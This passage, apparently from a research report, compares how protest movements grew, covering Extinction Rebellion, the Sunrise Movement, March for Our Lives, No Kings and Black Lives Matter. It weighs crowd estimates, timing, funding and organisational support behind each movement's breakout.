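Extinction Rebellion launched at a lucky moment. The UN climate panel had published its report on 1.5 degrees of warming on 8 October, three weeks before the Declaration. Rogers thinks the movement's course would have been very different without it. But the report alone can't explain the turnout in Parliament Square, because in mid-October, after its publication, only about 100 people had signed up for the event. Then the columnist George Monbiot mentioned the campaign in the *Guardian*, the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article, and sign-ups rose into the hundreds.

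The school strikes were still too small to explain the October breakout, though Greta Thunberg spoke at the Declaration. They may well have helped Extinction Rebellion in April 2019, a month after the first huge global strike. The Rapid Transition Alliance argues that the strikes made the public more willing to listen to the movement. It also cites frustration with national politics, which Brexit had stalled.

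The effects of the founders' methods and of timing are hard to separate, because the new methods and the UN climate report arrived within months of each other. One recruit's experience suggests that the two worked together. Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Pembrokeshire, writes in an afterword to the study by Saunders and colleagues that the report alarmed her and that Thunberg's example made her ashamed of standing by. She then went to a local Extinction Rebellion talk, which gave her something to do. Few of the millions of people who had heard about the report and Thunberg had such a talk nearby. Police arrested Vaughan twice in April 2019, and when she got home she helped set up a new group.

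### Who took part

Hallam wanted to recruit people beyond the usual environmental activists. To find out whether that had happened, Saunders and colleagues surveyed the London protests in April and October 2019, using much the same method as the surveys of school strikers. They gave out about 1,600 flyers, held 303 interviews on the spot and received 232 completed online questionnaires, a response rate of roughly 15%. They also collected details of 213 people charged after the April protests, partly by sitting in court on seven Fridays. For comparison, they had surveys of two conventional climate marches in London in 2009 and 2010.

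Among the Extinction Rebellion respondents, 10.4% had never been to a demonstration before, compared with 4.9% of the earlier marchers. Just over half had been to five or fewer, compared with about 35%. The authors conclude that the movement did draw in inexperienced protesters. However, the 10.4% represents only 22 people, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. The 10.4% figure is also about the same as the 10% average for demonstrations in general, and far below the 38% among the school strikers of March 2019.

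These people were prepared to take unusually large risks. Of the 94 defendants whom researchers heard plead guilty, only two had previous convictions for protest. People in earlier campaigns of civil disobedience had mostly relied on close ties with fellow activists before taking such risks, but some of these defendants had met for the first time in the police van. About a fifth of the respondents had come to the protest alone, compared with fewer than 3% of the striking school students. Only 19% of the respondents said somebody had specifically asked them to take part.

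By October the movement was relying more on its own members. The share who named fellow members as their main source of information about the protest rose from 6.4% in April to 28.1%, while the share naming social media fell from 31.9% to 20.2%. Of the October respondents, 69% had already taken part in Extinction Rebellion in some way and 85% belonged to a local group. The movement had formed a committed core within a year of its launch, though fewer complete newcomers seem to have been arriving.

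In other respects the recruits were typical activists. About 86% had a degree or were studying for one, roughly twice the national share, and almost none voted Conservative. The survey excluded anyone under 18. Young adults were also less likely to complete the questionnaire, but the researchers found no significant difference in protest experience between people who completed it and people who gave only an interview.

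### After the peak

Growth was already slowing when the pandemic stopped large gatherings in 2020. Some activists left for newer groups with narrower demands, including Just Stop Oil, which Hallam helped found. In December 2022 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop disrupting the public and put attendance ahead of arrests. According to an analysis of British newspapers cited by Carvalho and Gardner, coverage became no friendlier as a result.

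Extinction Rebellion first tested the new policy with The Big One, four days of lawful protest around Parliament in April 2023 that many other organisations supported. The group had hoped for 100,000 people, and the organisers estimated that tens of thousands came. By that estimate, the event was much larger than the Declaration of Rebellion and may have been among the largest the group ever held. With few arrests and little disruption, it had much less impact than the blockades of 2019.

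Extinction Rebellion's network of local groups shrank, most sharply in the United Kingdom, where it began. The number of groups there fell 45%, from 420 in 2021 to 230 by the spring of 2024. The number elsewhere fell only about 10%, from 845 to 758, though part of both declines came from the removal of groups that had stopped meeting earlier. Extinction Rebellion was still active at the end of 2026, when it had also taken up the issue of AI and joined that December's march.

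## The Sunrise Movement: eighteen months of preparation before one sit-in

On 13 November 2018, thirteen days after Extinction Rebellion's launch in London, about 200 young Americans held a sit-in at the Washington office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House of Representatives. They belonged to the Sunrise Movement, a youth organisation that wants a Green New Deal, a large government programme to cut emissions and create jobs. Few people had then heard of Sunrise or the Green New Deal. By the end of the year Sunrise had at least eight times as many local groups, which it calls hubs, but its protests were still small.

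### A grant, a borrowed office and the divestment campaigns

Sunrise's twelve founders had been climate activists for years. *Inside the Sunrise Movement (it didn't happen by accident)* (Matthews, Bowlin and Hulac, 2018) traces Sunrise back to 2013, when Evan Weber, Matthew Lichtash and a visiting professor at their university won a $30,000 grant to spend the summer writing a national climate plan. The Sierra Club, a long-established environmental organisation, let them work in its Washington office. Their 35-page plan relied heavily on carbon taxes. In January 2014 Weber set up a group to promote the plan, and he waited tables while he looked for support.

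Two other founders, Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash, came from a student network that pressed universities to sell their investments in oil and gas companies. Both had already led sit-ins, the tactic that later made Sunrise famous. Blazevic's lasted 33 days at Swarthmore College in 2015, and Prakash's at the University of Massachusetts in 2016 ended in 34 arrests. They had both concluded that campus campaigns would never build enough power to stop climate change.

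Older organisations also gave Sunrise money, with some early funding from the climate group 350.org and $50,000 from the Sierra Club Foundation. Greta Thunberg had started her school strike with a placard, whereas Sunrise had about 16 full-time staff and had raised roughly $1 million by December 2018.

Accounts differ on how long the founders planned. Matthews and colleagues give nine months, the magazine Mother Jones nearly a year, and First-Arai (2020), in *The Sunrise Movement Comes to Nashville*, a year and a half. The longest figure fits a student thesis by Lasoff (2020), *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing*, which puts the start in late 2015. There was probably no single first meeting that everyone counts from. In 2014 and 2015, several of the founders had taken courses in Momentum, an approach to organising that Extinction Rebellion's founders also used.

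### From the launch to the sit-ins

Sunrise launched in April 2017 and first appeared in public at a climate protest in Washington, where its organisers canvassed the crowd for supporters. Over the next year and a half they tried door-knocking, talks in schools and time capsules. In *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2*, two of the founders, Jaye and Lawrence (2022), identify "birddogging" as the tactic that took off. Young people confronted a politician face to face and filmed the exchange, which needed only a few people and very little training. One such confrontation, with a candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, got an 18-year-old into the *New York Times*.

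The group's main project in 2018 was Sunrise Semester, in which about 85 people spent several months campaigning in five states before the November congressional elections. Sunrise had also backed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a little-known candidate in New York who beat a senior Democrat in the primary. When the Democrats won the House, Sunrise planned a protest for the following week, before other groups were ready to act.

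Most accounts put the crowd at Pelosi's office at 200 or slightly more, though Mother Jones gives 150. Police arrested 51 people. Jaye and Lawrence recall that the 200 were nearly all of the group's active leadership, and that most came from Sunrise Semester. Sunrise Semester had 85 participants, so the second claim can only be right if it includes volunteers they had recruited. After 19 months of public work, Sunrise had brought out fewer people than Rising Up!, Extinction Rebellion's forerunner, had at Heathrow in 2016.

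A week later, supporters held more than 100 local protests in dozens of states. On 10 December they returned to Washington and occupied the offices of Pelosi and two other Democratic representatives. Sunrise's press release, which Common Dreams published as *1000+ Young People Sitting-in at Dem House Leadership Offices* (2018), reports more than 1,000 people in Washington, 300 outside Pelosi's San Francisco office and nearly 15 protests around the country. Jaye and Lawrence later put the Washington crowd at 1,500. The press release also reports that more than 800 people attended a training session the night before, which makes a crowd of about 1,000 plausible. However, all these figures come from the organisers.

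Whether this was a breakout depends on which earlier protests it is compared with. Turnout rose from 200 people in November to between 1,000 and 1,500 on 10 December, or five to 7.5 times as many. Adding San Francisco brings the December total to between 1,300 and 1,800, at most nine times the November figure. The smaller protests that day might have brought the rise to tenfold, but nobody seems to have published their size. Compared with the birddogging earlier in 2018, which took only a few people at a time, the rise was far more than tenfold. On that basis, Sunrise broke out on 10 December, about 20 months after its launch. Including the planning, its small phase lasted between 29 and 38 months.

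### Why newcomers joined and formed groups

Ocasio-Cortez, by then elected to Congress, came to the November sit-in. Weber said her star power took the protest "through the roof", and Mother Jones wrote that it might otherwise have been briefly reported and forgotten. Her presence also fit a story reporters were already following about infighting among Democrats. Sunrise was partly lucky that she came, but it had supported her when few others did.

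The protesters wanted Pelosi to create a select committee that would draft a Green New Deal. Supporters anywhere could easily repeat the demand by asking their own representative to endorse the committee, then see whether he or she did. Twenty-two Democrats in Congress had endorsed it by 10 December. Some senior Democrats objected to giving the new committee the power to write laws, and critics said that Sunrise was attacking its own allies. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and a senator introduced the Green New Deal as a non-binding resolution. Mother Jones reports that it had 78 backers in the two chambers that month.

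Sunrise had also planned how to take in newcomers. After each large protest it held a mass call, at which organisers explained the group to thousands of people and told them what to do next. After one protest against the Republican leader of the Senate, 1,000 people joined a call and 700 of them agreed to visit a congressional office in their home town. Weber had taken part in Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against inequality, and thought it had faded because supporters had no clear direction once the protests had the public's attention.

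The Nashville hub shows how this could work far from Washington. Four organisers decided to start the hub in February 2019. One member, Sudeep Ghantasala, had barely thought about climate change before he saw a video of the Pelosi sit-in. Another, Lauren Hindman, had assumed that Sunrise was just another climate group until she watched a video of young activists confronting a senator.

The intake methods alone can't have been enough. Sunrise's founders already knew them before November 2018, and one of their videos had brought national coverage, yet the group had only about a dozen hubs. The sit-in gave them far more people to take in. It also came five weeks after the UN climate panel's report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which Prakash cited at the December protest. Extinction Rebellion's launch and the Australian school strike took place in the same few weeks. Some of Sunrise's growth may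 therefore have come from a general rise in climate concern, and the three movements are not independent examples of rapid growth.

### Counting hubs and members

Sunrise Movement's *2018 Pelosi Sit In* says the group grew from a dozen hubs before the protest to over 100 by the end of 2018. Jaye and Lawrence roughly agree on the starting point, saying the earlier hubs could be counted on fingers and toes. First-Arai, however, writes that the group grew from 20 hubs to 260 during 2019, which conflicts with a jump in late 2018. She may have used a starting figure from before the sit-in. The later entries in the table come from Ellfeldt's *More than warming. How a climate group became diverse* (2020) and The Intercept's *Sunrise Movement, Founded to Fight Climate Change, Pivots to Fighting Trump* (2025).

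| Date | Hubs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 November 2018 | about 12 | Sunrise Movement |
| End of 2018 | over 100 | Sunrise Movement |
| Late 2019 | 200 | Mother Jones |
| End of 2019 | 260 | First-Arai |
| July 2020 | more than 380 launched since 2017 | Ellfeldt |
| September 2025 | more than 100 | The Intercept |

By Sunrise's figures, the number of hubs doubled about every 16 days between the sit-in and the end of 2018. If it then rose from 100 to 260 over 2019, it took almost nine months to double. By First-Arai's figures, there was no such burst, and the number of hubs doubled about every three months throughout 2019. Both sets of figures end at the same total, but they differ in how much of the growth came directly after the sit-in.

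Part of the later growth came from a programme that Sunrise adapted from the small groups of evangelical churches. Commons Library, which collects resources for activists, reports that Sunrise started 600 "strike circles" in autumn 2019. Each received six meeting agendas, short videos and a coach, and planned a local climate strike. More than 300 became lasting hubs. With the 200 hubs that Mother Jones reported in late 2019, that would make about 500, well above Ellfeldt's total for the following July. Either the 200 already included some of the circles or many of the new hubs never reached the national list.

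The number of members is less certain still. A spokeswoman told Ellfeldt that Sunrise couldn't give exact membership figures because it required no formal membership at the national level. For a 2019 vote on which presidential candidate to endorse, it counted about 10,000 people as active members. Mother Jones reports a claim of 15,000 members late that year, and First-Arai writes in April 2020 that about 20,000 young people were involved. These figures might show growth, but "active", "member" and "involved" could equally be three standards applied to the same people. Sunrise also said that its email list had tripled in three years, but didn't give its size. Its Twitter following, which is easier to check, tripled to about 30,000 within three weeks of the sit-in and reached 209,000 by July 2020.

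### Growth in organisation without growth in turnout

A sit-in in a politician's office, where space is limited, depends more on reporters and people willing to be arrested than on a large crowd. Sunrise was targeting a small number of Democrats and could reach them this way. Prakash said that 5,000 articles about climate change appeared in the two days after the November protest, or about 25 per participant.

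Hubs did not produce large crowds either. In September 2019 about a hundred people, some from other parts of the South, marched through Nashville to the mayor's office. About 30 people came to a protest there in December, timed to coincide with climate strikes around the world. Sunrise supporters also joined the enormous school strikes of September 2019, but those crowds are already counted under Fridays for Future, and nobody can say how many of the strikers Sunrise brought.

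The founders did want mass protest, and in August 2019 they began planning a "Mass Youth Uprising" for the weeks after the 2020 presidential election. It was to include the largest student strike yet, and they hoped to grow from thousands of participants to millions. The strike never took place, because the pandemic ruled out large gatherings and Bernie Sanders, the candidate Sunrise had endorsed, lost the Democratic primaries. Jaye and Lawrence still wonder what would have happened without the pandemic. Nothing in Sunrise's record shows that its hubs could have brought out millions of people.

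Comparing movements by turnout therefore makes Sunrise look much less successful than it was. Independent estimates put the 2018 March for Our Lives in Washington at more than a hundred times the size of Sunrise's protest that December. Turnout alone would put Sunrise in December 2018 about level with PauseAI in November 2026, regardless of how many hubs, staff or allies in Congress each had. But counting hubs can make a movement look more successful than it is, because four friends can found one. The 90 or so hubs that Sunrise gained in late 2018 may at first have had only a few hundred organisers between them.

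### From 2020 to the second sit-in

Lawrence (2022), in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*, puts the group's high point in February 2020, when Sanders won the Nevada caucus. Some hubs kept growing after that. An organiser in Washington, D.C., described an "explosion" of interest after the police killing of George Floyd that May. But national campaigns lost direction, and by March 2022 some hubs had turned to local politics or pandemic relief while others had dissolved. Jaye and Lawrence blame a model that recruited quickly but gave people little to do locally once the national campaign stalled. Members who stayed grew tired of repeatedly pressuring the same representative. In hindsight, Jaye and Lawrence would have put more work into local organising in 2019, while the group was still growing.

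By September 2025 Sunrise had more than 100 hubs. The 2020 figure of 380 included every hub ever launched, so the two aren't directly comparable, but most of the earlier hubs had probably closed. In *Rising to the Moment*, the executive director, Shiney-Ajay, admits that a campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters had struggled to attract young people or hubs earlier that year. That September, 74% of hub delegates voted to widen the group's mission to fighting authoritarianism under Donald Trump.

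Sunrise Movement's *2025 Impact Report* lists 40 new hubs, 1,600 new members and 32,200 participants at 1,300 hub events, an average of about 25 per event. The group says young people were signing up in record numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the 15,000 members it claimed in 2019 unless it has since become stricter about who counts as a member.

On 12 November 2026, a week after the Democrats had again done well in congressional elections, Sunrise occupied the office of Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate. The protesters wanted to replace him and end the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority of senators block most bills. Democracy Now!'s *Youth Climate Activists Protest in Chuck Schumer’s Office* (2026) reports that hundreds of people took part, and KQED's *Democrats Are Coming Into Power. Youth Want Them to Use It* reports 54 arrests, three more than at Pelosi's office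 eight years earlier.

The sociologist Dana Fisher thinks it is too soon to take the protest as a sign that the climate movement is back. Fisher (2026) points out in *What's Next for the Climate Movement?* that only one of the four campaigns on Sunrise's website was directly about climate change, while two opposed the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The founders' bet on elections had brought at least one lasting result. Sunrise Movement announced that month that Lawrence had just won a seat in Congress.

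## March for Our Lives and No Kings: mass protest within weeks or months

Sunrise took about 20 months to bring out 1,000 people on one day. March for Our Lives, the American students' campaign against gun violence, brought out more than a million people 38 days after the shooting that prompted it. The protests that became No Kings began with a Reddit post in late January 2025, and by early April around a million people were marching against Donald Trump's second presidency. Neither movement stayed small for long, and both could use people, money and organisations that earlier campaigns had gathered.

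### From the Parkland shooting to the march

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Less than a week later, surviving students announced a march in Washington, according to Check Your Fact.

School walkouts came first, on 14 March, four weeks after the shooting. Good Authority reports that between 1.12 and 1.68 million students took part at about 4,470 schools, more places than anyone had recorded for a single day of protest in the United States. Teachers or other staff walked out with the students in more than 1,675 cases. The student total probably includes some who weren't protesting in the usual sense, since some schools held an assembly or a prayer service instead of a walkout, and some events encouraged kindness and took no position on guns. The researchers couldn't tell how often students, rather than administrators,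 had chosen the theme.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which adds up local reports, estimated that 1.38 to 2.18 million people took part in the march on 24 March, at 763 locations in the United States. According to Good Authority, the consortium had crowd sizes for 83.5% of the locations and left 84 marches abroad out of its estimate.

Washington accounts for three-quarters of the gap between the two totals. The low total uses an analytics firm's estimate of 202,796 people at the peak, and the high total uses a claim of 800,000 from the organisers, who had applied for a permit for 500,000. The second image analysis and the Metro's passenger numbers also support the lower figure. With the firm's estimate for Washington and the high estimates everywhere else, the national total is 1.58 million. The true total was therefore probably closer to 1.4 million than to 2.2 million, not including the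 uncounted locations.

Most people marched outside Washington, 85% of them on the low count. According to Clemens, city authorities reported 175,000 marchers in New York. In Cedar Falls, Iowa, about 25 people turned out even though snow had forced the organisers to postpone the local march. Florida had 62 of the march locations, or 8.1%, compared with 3.5% for the 2017 Women's March. The shooting evidently had its strongest effect near where it happened, but more than nine in ten of the marches took place in other states.

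The movement stayed small for 38 days after the shooting, or 28 if the walkouts count as part of it. A doubling time means little here because the campaign's first coordinated day was also its largest. Eighteen Parkland students signed a newspaper advertisement for the march, and growth from 18 people to 1.38 million in 38 days gives a doubling time of 2.3 days, but there were no protests of 36, 72 and 144 people along the way.

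### What the Parkland students could draw on

*Student Activists and Celebrity Donors* (Walsh, 2018) describes how adults helped the students. By 11 March, less than four weeks after they began, the organisers had raised just over $3 million on GoFundMe. Few new protest groups have that much money so early. The software executive Marc Benioff gave $1 million, and Oprah Winfrey and the Clooneys gave $500,000 each. The students still used their advertisement to ask companies for more, including money to bring other students to Washington.

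Youth Empower, a division of the Women's March, sponsored the walkouts. The Women's March had held its second national march two months earlier, in January 2018, with 1.86 to 2.64 million people at 407 locations. March for Our Lives therefore didn't need to draw more people than had just marched against Trump, though nobody has shown how much the two crowds overlapped. In a poll that Good Authority cites, nearly one in five Americans said they had attended a protest or rally since the beginning of 2016. Many of the people the students wanted to reach already knew what a march was like and had friends who might come along.

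The campaign for stricter gun laws was also much older than the students' group. National organisations such as Everytown for Gun Safety already had supporters across the country, and many towns had residents who had lost someone in an earlier shooting. One organiser in Hartford, Connecticut, was related to the principal killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Good Authority praises the Parkland students for their public speaking, their use of social media and their coalitions with people affected by gun violence in cities such as Baltimore and Chicago.

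No march as large as March for Our Lives followed the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting, in which a gunman killed 20 young children and six members of staff. This may be partly because the surviving children were six or seven years old, whereas the Parkland survivors were teenagers who could give interviews and lead a campaign. Another difference is that there had been no recent wave of marches then whose organisers, volunteers and contact lists a new campaign could use. Two shootings are too few to show which difference mattered more.

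In June 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, March for Our Lives called another national day of marches, but far fewer people came than in 2018. By then the movement was well known and had four years of experience, and the shooting was at least as shocking as the one in Parkland.

### From 50501 to No Kings

In late January 2025, a Reddit user called Evolved_Fungi proposed that people protest in all 50 states on the same day. The resulting network was called 50501, for 50 protests, 50 states and one day (later changed to "one movement"). It held its first protests on 5 February, about two weeks after Trump returned to office.

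Nobody seems to have made a careful count of that day. 50501 told reporters that there had been nearly 80 protests in 88 cities, which is hard to make sense of. Two versions of the same NPR report also differ. MPR News' *Protests are set to take place on Presidents Day. Here is why* (2025) puts turnout in the hundreds, while Michigan Public (2025) puts it in the thousands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported some 200 people in Philadelphia alone, so thousands is more likely. The movement later claimed 72,000 people at 67 protests, which would average more than 1,000 per protest, about five times the crowd reported in Philadelphia, one of the country's largest cities.

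More protests followed on Presidents' Day, 17 February, and on 4 March. On 5 April, 50501 joined larger organisations in a coordinated day of protest called Hands Off. Waging Nonviolence's *American Spring?* (2025) gives the consortium's count of 1,145 protests that day, with between 919,000 and 1.5 million people at the 86% of events for which it had crowd sizes. Some accounts claimed 5 million. Two weeks later, on 19 April, the consortium counted 928 protests but only 277,000 to 322,000 people. It had crowd sizes for just 64% of those events, though missing data can hardly explain a fall of about three-quarters.

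The first day to become widely known as No Kings was 14 June 2025, when Trump held a military parade in Washington on his 79th birthday. The consortium estimated that 2 to 4.8 million people took part, while the organisers said 5 million. *"No Kings Day" protests turn out millions, rebuking Trump*, published in the data journalist's newsletter Strength In Numbers, gives 4 to 6 million. Volunteers had collected reports of 2.6 million people at about 40% of the events, and the newsletter scaled this figure up, assuming that the other events were similar. This may overstate turnout, because unreported events tend to be small.

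The June protest in Philadelphia drew around 100,000 people, according to *Tracking Activism and Resistance at the No Kings Day of Action*, from CECE, an American University research centre that surveyed the crowd. That was 500 times the size of the city's February protest, held 129 days earlier. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, since Philadelphia hosted the main national event in June and the organisers held none in Washington.

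The second No Kings day, on 18 October 2025, had almost 3,000 events, according to *CECE Team Surveys NoKings Day 2.0 Participants in Washington D.C.*, also from American University's CECE. The organisers announced a turnout of nearly 7 million. Volunteers again built an independent count, and The Xylom's *Saturday Might Be Largest Single-Day Protest in US History* reports that so many of them edited the spreadsheet at once that it repeatedly broke. Their first estimate was 4.2 to 5.8 million. After more reports came in, Morris (2025), in *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever*, gave a median estimate of 5 million and an upper bound of 6.5 million.

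The organisers claimed that 8 million people took part in the third No Kings day, on 28 March 2026. If they overstated the crowd by the same proportion as in October, the number was about 5.7 million. Good Morning America's *'No Kings' protests draw large crowds in cities, towns across US* (2026) reports protests in more than 3,000 cities and towns. Since the October protests, federal officers had killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and the United States had gone to war with Iran.

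| Date | Events | Independent estimate | Claims by organisers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 (50501) | nearly 80 | hundreds or thousands (press) | 72,000 |
| 5 April 2025 (Hands Off) | 1,145 | 0.9 to 1.5 million | 5 million |
| 19 April 2025 | 928 | 277,000 to 322,000 | |
| 14 June 2025 (No Kings) | over 2,100 | 2 to 4.8 million, or 4 to 6 million | 5 million |
| 18 October 2025 (No Kings) | almost 3,000 | 5 million, at most 6.5 million | nearly 7 million |
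| 28 March 2026 (No Kings) | over 3,000 | | 8 million |
| 17 October 2026 (No Kings: Vote Early) | about 3,000 | | 9 million |

By the usual definition, 5 February was probably already a breakout, since one person's post had led to more than 1,000 protesters within about two weeks. If 5 February instead counts as the movement's beginning, the breakout came 59 days later, on 5 April. Turnout rose more than tenfold between the two dates, even if 72,000 people protested in February.

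Growth after June 2025 is less certain than the organisers' figures suggest. Those figures rose from 5 million people to 7 million and then 8 million, but the volunteers' counts, which used similar methods both times, give a midpoint of 5 million for June and a median of 5 million for October. The number of events clearly rose, so the protests may have spread to more places without drawing many more people.

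### The fourth day, aimed at voters

The organisers designed the most recent No Kings day, on 17 October 2026, to get people to vote early in that November's congressional elections. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) puts turnout at 9 million and calls it the movement's largest yet. The figure is almost certainly wrong, because it would require an average of 3,000 people at each of 3,000 events, and only a couple of hundred came to the event in the capital, according to News From The States' *In the nation's capital, rallygoers hoist umbrellas at No Kings get-out-the-vote event* (2026).

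Sympathetic writers were more cautious. Hubbell (2026), in *Why protests matter*, thought the total was probably in the millions but had no precise estimate. Froomkin (2026), in *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*, called the day "vastly smaller than the first three". Froomkin's judgement deserves more weight than the newspaper's figure because a supporter has little reason to play down the turnout.

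A small crowd wasn't necessarily a failure, since the purpose was to march people to a ballot box. A co-founder of Indivisible, one of the groups behind the protests, said that early voting was up 51% on 2022 in postal districts with a No Kings event, compared with about 32% overall. But districts with enough keen opponents of Trump to host an event would probably have seen more early voting anyway.

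### The groups behind the call

Most of the organisations that organised No Kings were older than 50501, some by decades. Axios (2025) lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Human Rights Campaign, Indivisible and MoveOn alongside 50501 as organisers of the October 2025 protests. A teachers' union or a civil liberties group can write to members in thousands of towns on the day it decides to support a protest, while a new group would first have to find those people.

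Indivisible is the closest link to the protests of Trump's first term. It began in late 2016 with an online handbook in which former congressional staff explained how to pressure members of Congress. *Resistance is alive and well in the United States* (Chenoweth, Pressman and Hammam, 2025) reports that many people went from the 2017 Women's March into Indivisible and similar groups, which were still active eight years later. Even 50501 had help from an older organisation within weeks, when it coordinated its Presidents' Day protests with Political Revolution, a group that had grown out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign.

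Local hosts did much of the organising. American University's CECE surveyed 214 people who had organised June protests in their own towns. According to preliminary results, 85% were women and the median age was 67. Many were old enough to have retired, which may have given them more time to find a site and recruit volunteers. After the June protests, the coalition offered newcomers something further to do, much as Sunrise had done with its mass calls. More than 130,000 people registered for an online training session in nonviolent protest on 16 July (Waging Nonviolence, 2025).

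The large protest days also came on top of constant smaller protests. Chenoweth and colleagues counted more than 2,085 in February 2025, over twice as many as in February 2017. By mid-June the total since the inauguration had passed 15,000, three times as many as in the same period of Trump's first term. Each needed organisers, so by the first No Kings day people in thousands of places had recent practice at organising protests.

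This network reached well beyond the big cities. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School (2025), Chenoweth said about 38% of US counties had at least one protest in June 2025. In places that voted heavily for Trump, average participation had risen from 2 people per 10,000 in his first term to 7 in his second, still a very small share. Organisers of the March 2026 protests told the Associated Press that two-thirds of the people who had signed up lived outside major urban centres (*'No Kings' rallies draw crowds across Europe, US, including in Pennsylvania*, 2026).

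### Were the protests spontaneous?

"Spontaneous" can mean that people decided to protest without much prompting, or that nobody planned the event. Both movements were fairly spontaneous in the first sense. On 13 February 2018 no one in Parkland was planning a national march, and in early 2025 a stranger's Reddit post was enough to get people making flyers for their own towns. The Inquirer reported that the February protest in Philadelphia had no main organisers.

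The second meaning fits only those first 50501 protests. March for Our Lives had a permit, a budget of millions and, four days beforehand, a list of more than 700 local marches, close to the 763 that the consortium eventually counted. Jeremy Pressman, one of the consortium's directors, told Walsh that turnout could exceed a million. By contrast, a week before the global school strike of March 2019, organisers had registered only about an eighth of the events. The No Kings coalition also chose its dates long in advance, announcing the March 2026 protests in January.

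Comparing February with April 2025 gives a rough idea of what the organisations added. On 5 February, a loose online network produced about 80 protests. Two months later, with Indivisible and other large groups involved, there were 1,145. Some of the increase must have come from growing anger, because in those weeks the administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees and Elon Musk, who was leading the cuts, became a target of protests. But people still had to get permits and tell others in small towns where to meet. Online membership was no substitute for this work. By mid-February, 50501 reportedly had more than 600,000 members on the chat platform Discord, many times the number who had protested on the street.

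The organisers of both movements mainly had to convince people who already agreed with them to turn up on a particular day. They didn't need to spend years persuading people that there was a problem, because Americans had known about school shootings for decades and Trump had already been president once. In June 2025 his average approval rating was 44%, so even 5 million protesters were only a small share of the people who opposed him.

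Turnout still depended on timing. On 18 January 2025, two days before Trump took office again, the successor to the Women's March drew a smaller crowd than the original had in 2017. The April protests had the same opponent, most of the same organisations and probably most of the same potential marchers. By then, however, the new administration had begun to act, and people had specific decisions to protest against.

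No Kings had no long period as a small movement, even if its history is counted from the founding of Indivisible. That count makes it more than eight years old in April 2025, but Indivisible had been small for only a few weeks before the Women's March brought millions of people onto the streets. The older organisations took far longer to build, and most of them were built for other causes.

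## Movements that stayed small for years or never grew

The movements most people can name drew crowds or won attention. Treating them as typical is survivorship bias, which means judging from successes alone because failures left little record. A group that gives up after two years with forty members rarely has its history written. Even the slow and unsuccessful movements with usable figures were well known enough for someone to count their protests.

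### Black Lives Matter, 2013 to 2020

In July 2013 a Florida jury acquitted George Zimmerman, who had shot dead Trayvon Martin, an unarmed black teenager. The activist Alicia Garza responded with a Facebook post saying that black lives mattered, and she, Patrisse Cullors and Opal Tometi turned the phrase into a Twitter hashtag. In *Beyond the Hashtags*, Freelon, McIlwain and Clark (2016) distinguish the hashtag from the later organisation of the same name, which had approved chapters, and from the much wider movement against police violence, which also shared the name. Most people in the online discussion did not belong to a chapter.

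The hashtag #BlackLivesMatter hardly spread in its first year. It appeared 5,106 times in the second half of 2013, or about 30 times a day, according to the Pew Research Center (2016). Freelon and colleagues, who bought a year's worth of public tweets from Twitter, found only 48 uses in June 2014. Their data leave out deleted tweets, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable, but daily use had apparently fallen by about 95%.

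On 17 July 2014 New York police killed Eric Garner, yet the hashtag's total for July was only 398. On 9 August an officer shot dead Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and protests followed there. The August total was 52,288, more than a thousand times the June figure. Garner's death may have prepared people to react to Brown's, or the Ferguson protests may have caused the increase by giving people something new to post about every day.

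The protests also came in bursts. Campbell (2021), in *Black Lives Matter's Effect on Police Lethal Use-of-Force*, counted 1,724 protests between August 2014 and the end of 2019 in places with at least 20,000 inhabitants. About 54% of first local protests took place in the second half of 2014, and another 17% in the second half of 2016, after police killed Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. The remaining first protests were spread fairly evenly over 2015 and 2017 to 2019. Protests continued in those quieter years because a place that had held one typically held three in its first year and one or two a year after that.

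Total turnout over the six years was nearly 350,000, according to a Vox article on Campbell's research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Vox on BLM* (2021). That is about 200 people per protest. The total doesn't separate 2014 from 2016, but the burst of late 2014 was almost certainly a breakout, about 13 months after the hashtag first appeared. It is less clear how small the movement was before then, because Campbell's count starts on the day Brown died, and people had already protested Zimmerman's acquittal in the summer of 2013.

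The much larger wave began after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. *Black Lives Matter May Be the Largest Movement in U.S. History*, a *New York Times* analysis reposted by Portside, puts turnout on the peak day, 6 June, at half a million. Based on the Vox figure, that is more than the total turnout over the previous six years.

| Period | Protests | People |
|---|---|---|
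| August 2014 to December 2019 | 1,724 | nearly 350,000 |
| 6 June 2020 | more than 700 | about 500,000 |
| Late May to early July 2020 | more than 4,700 | 15 to 26 million, from polls |
| Late May 2020 to early 2021 | nearly 12,000 | 2.7 million, from crowd reports |

In the last two rows, the polls give at least five times as many people as the crowd reports, and for a shorter period. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Contours of the George Floyd Uprising* says the true number was surely much higher than 2.7 million, since its counting rules err on the low side. But a person who went to five marches counts five times in the crowd reports and only once in a poll, which makes the gap harder to explain. Some people probably told pollsters they had protested when they hadn't. The *Times* calculated that if only half of those who said they had protested were telling the truth, more than seven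 million took part.

On its largest day the wave was smaller than March for Our Lives and much smaller than the Women's March, but turnout on a single day is a poor measure of a movement that lets each town choose its own dates. The wave was exceptional because it averaged 140 demonstrations a day for more than a month and reached so many places. ACLED (2021), a project that records political violence and protest, separately counted more than 11,000 demonstrations in nearly 3,000 places over the following year.

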